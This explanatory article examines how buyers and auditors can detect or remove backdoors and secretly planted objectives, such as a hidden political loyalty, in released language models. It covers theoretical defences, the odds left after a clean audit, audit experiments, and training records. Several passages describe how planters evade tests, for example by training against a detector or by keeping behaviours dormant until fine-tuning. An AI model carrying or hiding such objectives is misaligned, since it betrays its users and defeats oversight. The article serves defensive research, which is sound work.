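*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that someone could remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash germs off their hands without seeing them.

Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a random 5% of sums, and a user needs x + y. The user can pick a random number r, calculate x + r and y − r, and add the results. All three calculations are right at least 85% of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common answer, an error is very unlikely. This works even if the calculator gets x + y itself wrong, and the user doesn't find out whether it does.

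Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The proof's only assumption about the model or its maker is that the model is accurate on average, which the user can check with a few samples. For linear functions, the protection covers every input, including one the attacker chose, but the model must be very accurate. With 100 input variables, the basic method guarantees an answer to within 1 only if the model is normally accurate to within 0.0005.

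The right reply to a request for a speech about taxes isn't close to a polynomial in the words of the request. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, lists as an open question whether natural language has any structure that would serve the same purpose. A user could rephrase a question many times and take the most common answer, which might get around a trigger that is a fixed phrase. This wouldn't help if the trigger were the topic, because every rephrasing would keep the topic.

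### Checking one input instead of the whole model

A user may only need to know whether the current input triggers a backdoor, not whether the model has one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an original function, receives a random trigger, and makes a backdoored function that must differ from the original on the trigger but can differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

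A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if, and only if, ε, the share of inputs the backdoor affects, is small compared with 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible combination. In neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's plain-language account of its work. In a model with a billion parameters, the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The defender trains new models on the suspect model's outputs for random inputs, then takes a vote among the new models' outputs. A trigger this rare will hardly ever appear among those inputs, so the new models don't learn the backdoor.

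Realistic limits on computing change the result. Efficient defence is still possible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that the kind of obfuscation Kalavasis and colleagues used is possible. The result covers the worst case, so an ordinary language model may be much easier to defend.

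The game is also easier for the defender than real life, because the attacker can't choose the trigger. If they could, defence would generally be impossible.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

The value of a clean result depends on the same two rates as in Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem:

odds after = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

If 50 of 1,000 models have a planted objective, a test that catches half of them and never flags a clean model will pass 975 models. Of those, 25, or about 2.6%, have a planted objective. A clean result therefore halves the odds that a model has one, from 1:19 to 1:38.

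| Tests that found nothing | Share of planted objectives they would catch | Chance that one remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
| One test | 50% | 2.6% |
| Three independent tests | 87.5% | 0.65% |
| Three tests with the same blind spot | 50% | 2.6% |
| One test that the planter prepared for | 5% | 4.8% |

Suppose each of three tests catches half of all hidden objectives. If the tests are independent, an objective that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so each test halves the number that remain. But if all three miss the same half, the second and third catch nothing that the first didn't.

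Most real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 40% of planted objectives are already in the base model, where comparisons with the base can't find them, and each comparison catches five-sixths of the rest. Each comparison still catches 50% overall. Three clean comparisons leave a 2.08% chance of a planted objective, and a thousand would leave 2.06%. To get lower, the auditor needs a test that doesn't rely on the base model.

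False alarms hardly affect what a clean result means. If the single test also flagged 10% of models with no hidden agenda, the chance of a hidden agenda after a clean result would be 2.8% instead of 2.6%. But false alarms matter a great deal when the test flags a model, because only about 21% of flagged models would have a hidden agenda.

The 5% starting figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many published models have a planted objective. A buyer who starts at 30%, perhaps because the publisher has a strong motive, should still put the chance at 17.6% after the same clean test. If a backdoor is undetectable, the test's power equals its false-alarm rate, and a clean result doesn't change the odds.

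### Why success on model organisms is not a detection rate

The 50% in this example is a share of the objectives that real attackers plant. Researchers have no sample of those objectives, so they measure success on models they built themselves. On AuditBench, for instance, the investigator with the best tool succeeded in 58% of runs. Anyone who put 58% into the formula would be assuming that attackers choose their objectives and training methods much as the benchmark's designers did.

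Model organisms may be easier to catch than real threats because researchers make them with few resources. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, starting from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoored models mostly kept their general abilities, but their accuracy on TruthfulQA changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. Many words other than the planted trigger also got models to comply with harmful requests. A buyer who noticed such faults might reject the model without suspecting a backdoor.

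Hughes and colleagues argue that only backdoors that would pass an ordinary evaluation are worth defending against. Suppose an ordinary evaluation would catch 80 of 100 backdoored test models, and a new test catches only the same 80. The new test scores 80%, but it catches none of the 20 models that the ordinary evaluation would miss.

Finding the trigger was hard even in these crude models, and even when the defender knew what the attacker wanted. A standard method that adjusts a prompt step by step found general ways around the models' safeguards but never found the planted trigger. The best method found the trigger 42% of the time.

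Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, partly because ordinary models are full of harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" switch a model's language. A search for anything that behaves like a trigger would turn up many such harmless behaviours. The claim seems too strong, because Khilar's method ranked trigger words highly without using the planted behaviour, though it failed once the attacker trained against it.

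Small test sets add further uncertainty. Microsoft's trigger scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would also raise none in about 5% of such tests.

### What auditors found in secretly loyal models

Lamerton and Roger measured how much detection depends on what the auditor knows. They audited models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with a loyalty to the same politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met its condition.

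The simplest audits used five techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the first words of its answer for it. Each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge produced 30 answers.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
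| That secret loyalties exist, and whom this one serves | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model |

Knowing who the politician was helped, but knowing only the condition didn't. Once the politician was known, direct questions worked best on the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model wasn't clearly harder or easier to audit than the smallest.

These percentages are shares of answers, not of models. The 17% was five answers out of 30, and the unmodified models gave no such answers, so an auditor who recognised those five would have caught the model. But Lamerton and Roger checked each answer by hand, knowing exactly what the loyalty looked like. An auditor who knew only a politician's name might have dismissed some of the five as ordinary political opinion.

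Petri, the automated auditor, held longer conversations with the models. Its scores were largely the same for loyal and unmodified models unless it was given both the politician and the condition. When it was given both, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model. But the smallest unmodified model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, because the prompts were extreme enough to draw such answers from a model with no loyalty. All these figures are rough because there were only 20 conversations per model.

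Comparing rates across politicians worked better than looking at one rate. With full knowledge, the fixed prompts drew loyal answers from the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor could in principle repeat this for every plausible principal and condition, but testing 25 principals under 40 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations, and the right condition might not be among the 40.

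Auditors who didn't know the principal almost never detected this loyalty, so a clean result from such an audit would barely change the odds that a model has one like it. The detection rates may be low partly because the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in ones resembling its training. A more reliable loyalty would be more useful to an attacker but might also be easier to find.

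Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors will probably also need to examine models' internals and monitor training data.

### Imperfect tests still raise the planter's costs

A test can still be worth running when an attacker can prepare for it, because preparation takes work and some would-be attackers will give up or make mistakes. Subtler objectives already take more training examples to plant. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, a fixed phrase with a fixed reply took fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000. The attacker also has to keep the model good enough for people to use, which Hughes and colleagues' low-effort methods often failed to do.

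Deterrence can matter more than detection. Suppose that, once buyers start running a test, 25 of the 50 planters among the 1,000 publishers release honest models instead. The other 25 prepare so well that the test catches only 5% of them. About 2.4% of the models that pass then have a planted objective, slightly lower than the 2.6% left by a test that catches half of the planted objectives but deters nobody.

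The extra work of preparing a model to pass may be too little to deter a determined attacker. A single added penalty during training was enough to defeat Khilar's test, and an intelligence agency could do much more. Auditors can make this preparation harder by keeping some tests private or choosing them at random. Anyone who kept a copy of the open weights can also test them again with methods that didn't exist when the attacker released them.

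### What training records add

A trustworthy account of how the publisher made a model changes the odds of a planted objective before the buyer runs any tests. If good records reduce the initial chance from 5% to 1%, a clean result from one test that catches half of planted objectives reduces it to about 0.5%. Without records, clean results from three independent tests of that kind would leave a higher chance.

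Records can also make the tests more powerful by supplying the trusted base model or training recipe that many weight comparisons need. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process might expose a backdoor even when the finished model is unreadable. In their worst-case construction, a defender with the secret key used to make the backdoor could easily detect the trigger.

Training data can reveal an objective directly. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets for suspicious content. When 12.5% of the data taught the loyalty, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were poisoned. At 3.125%, three got the highest rating, and one was poisoned. The monitor probably missed more than half of the poisoned conversations in these samples, but an investigator needs only one good lead. Text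 that passes on a preference without mentioning it, as in the Phantom Transfer experiment, could get past such a monitor.

The publisher could also delete the incriminating examples before sharing the data. A record of the training data is therefore stronger evidence if someone else holds it, or if the publisher committed to it before training, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset.

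A cryptographic proof could go further and show that a particular training run produced a particular model. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that proving the agreed algorithm ran on the agreed data isn't enough, because in their one-layer networks the trainer could plant a backdoor just by choosing the random numbers used in training. The buyer would have to supply those numbers, or the trainer would have to prove that they were truly random. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. And as Alam and Saalmann note, it doesn't protect against poisoned data, so a publisher could prove that it had followed its procedure on a dataset that taught the model a secret loyalty.

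Records and test results also need to identify the exact file they describe. Some planted behaviours can stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the model, compresses it or runs it on other hardware, so an edited copy needs its own tests.
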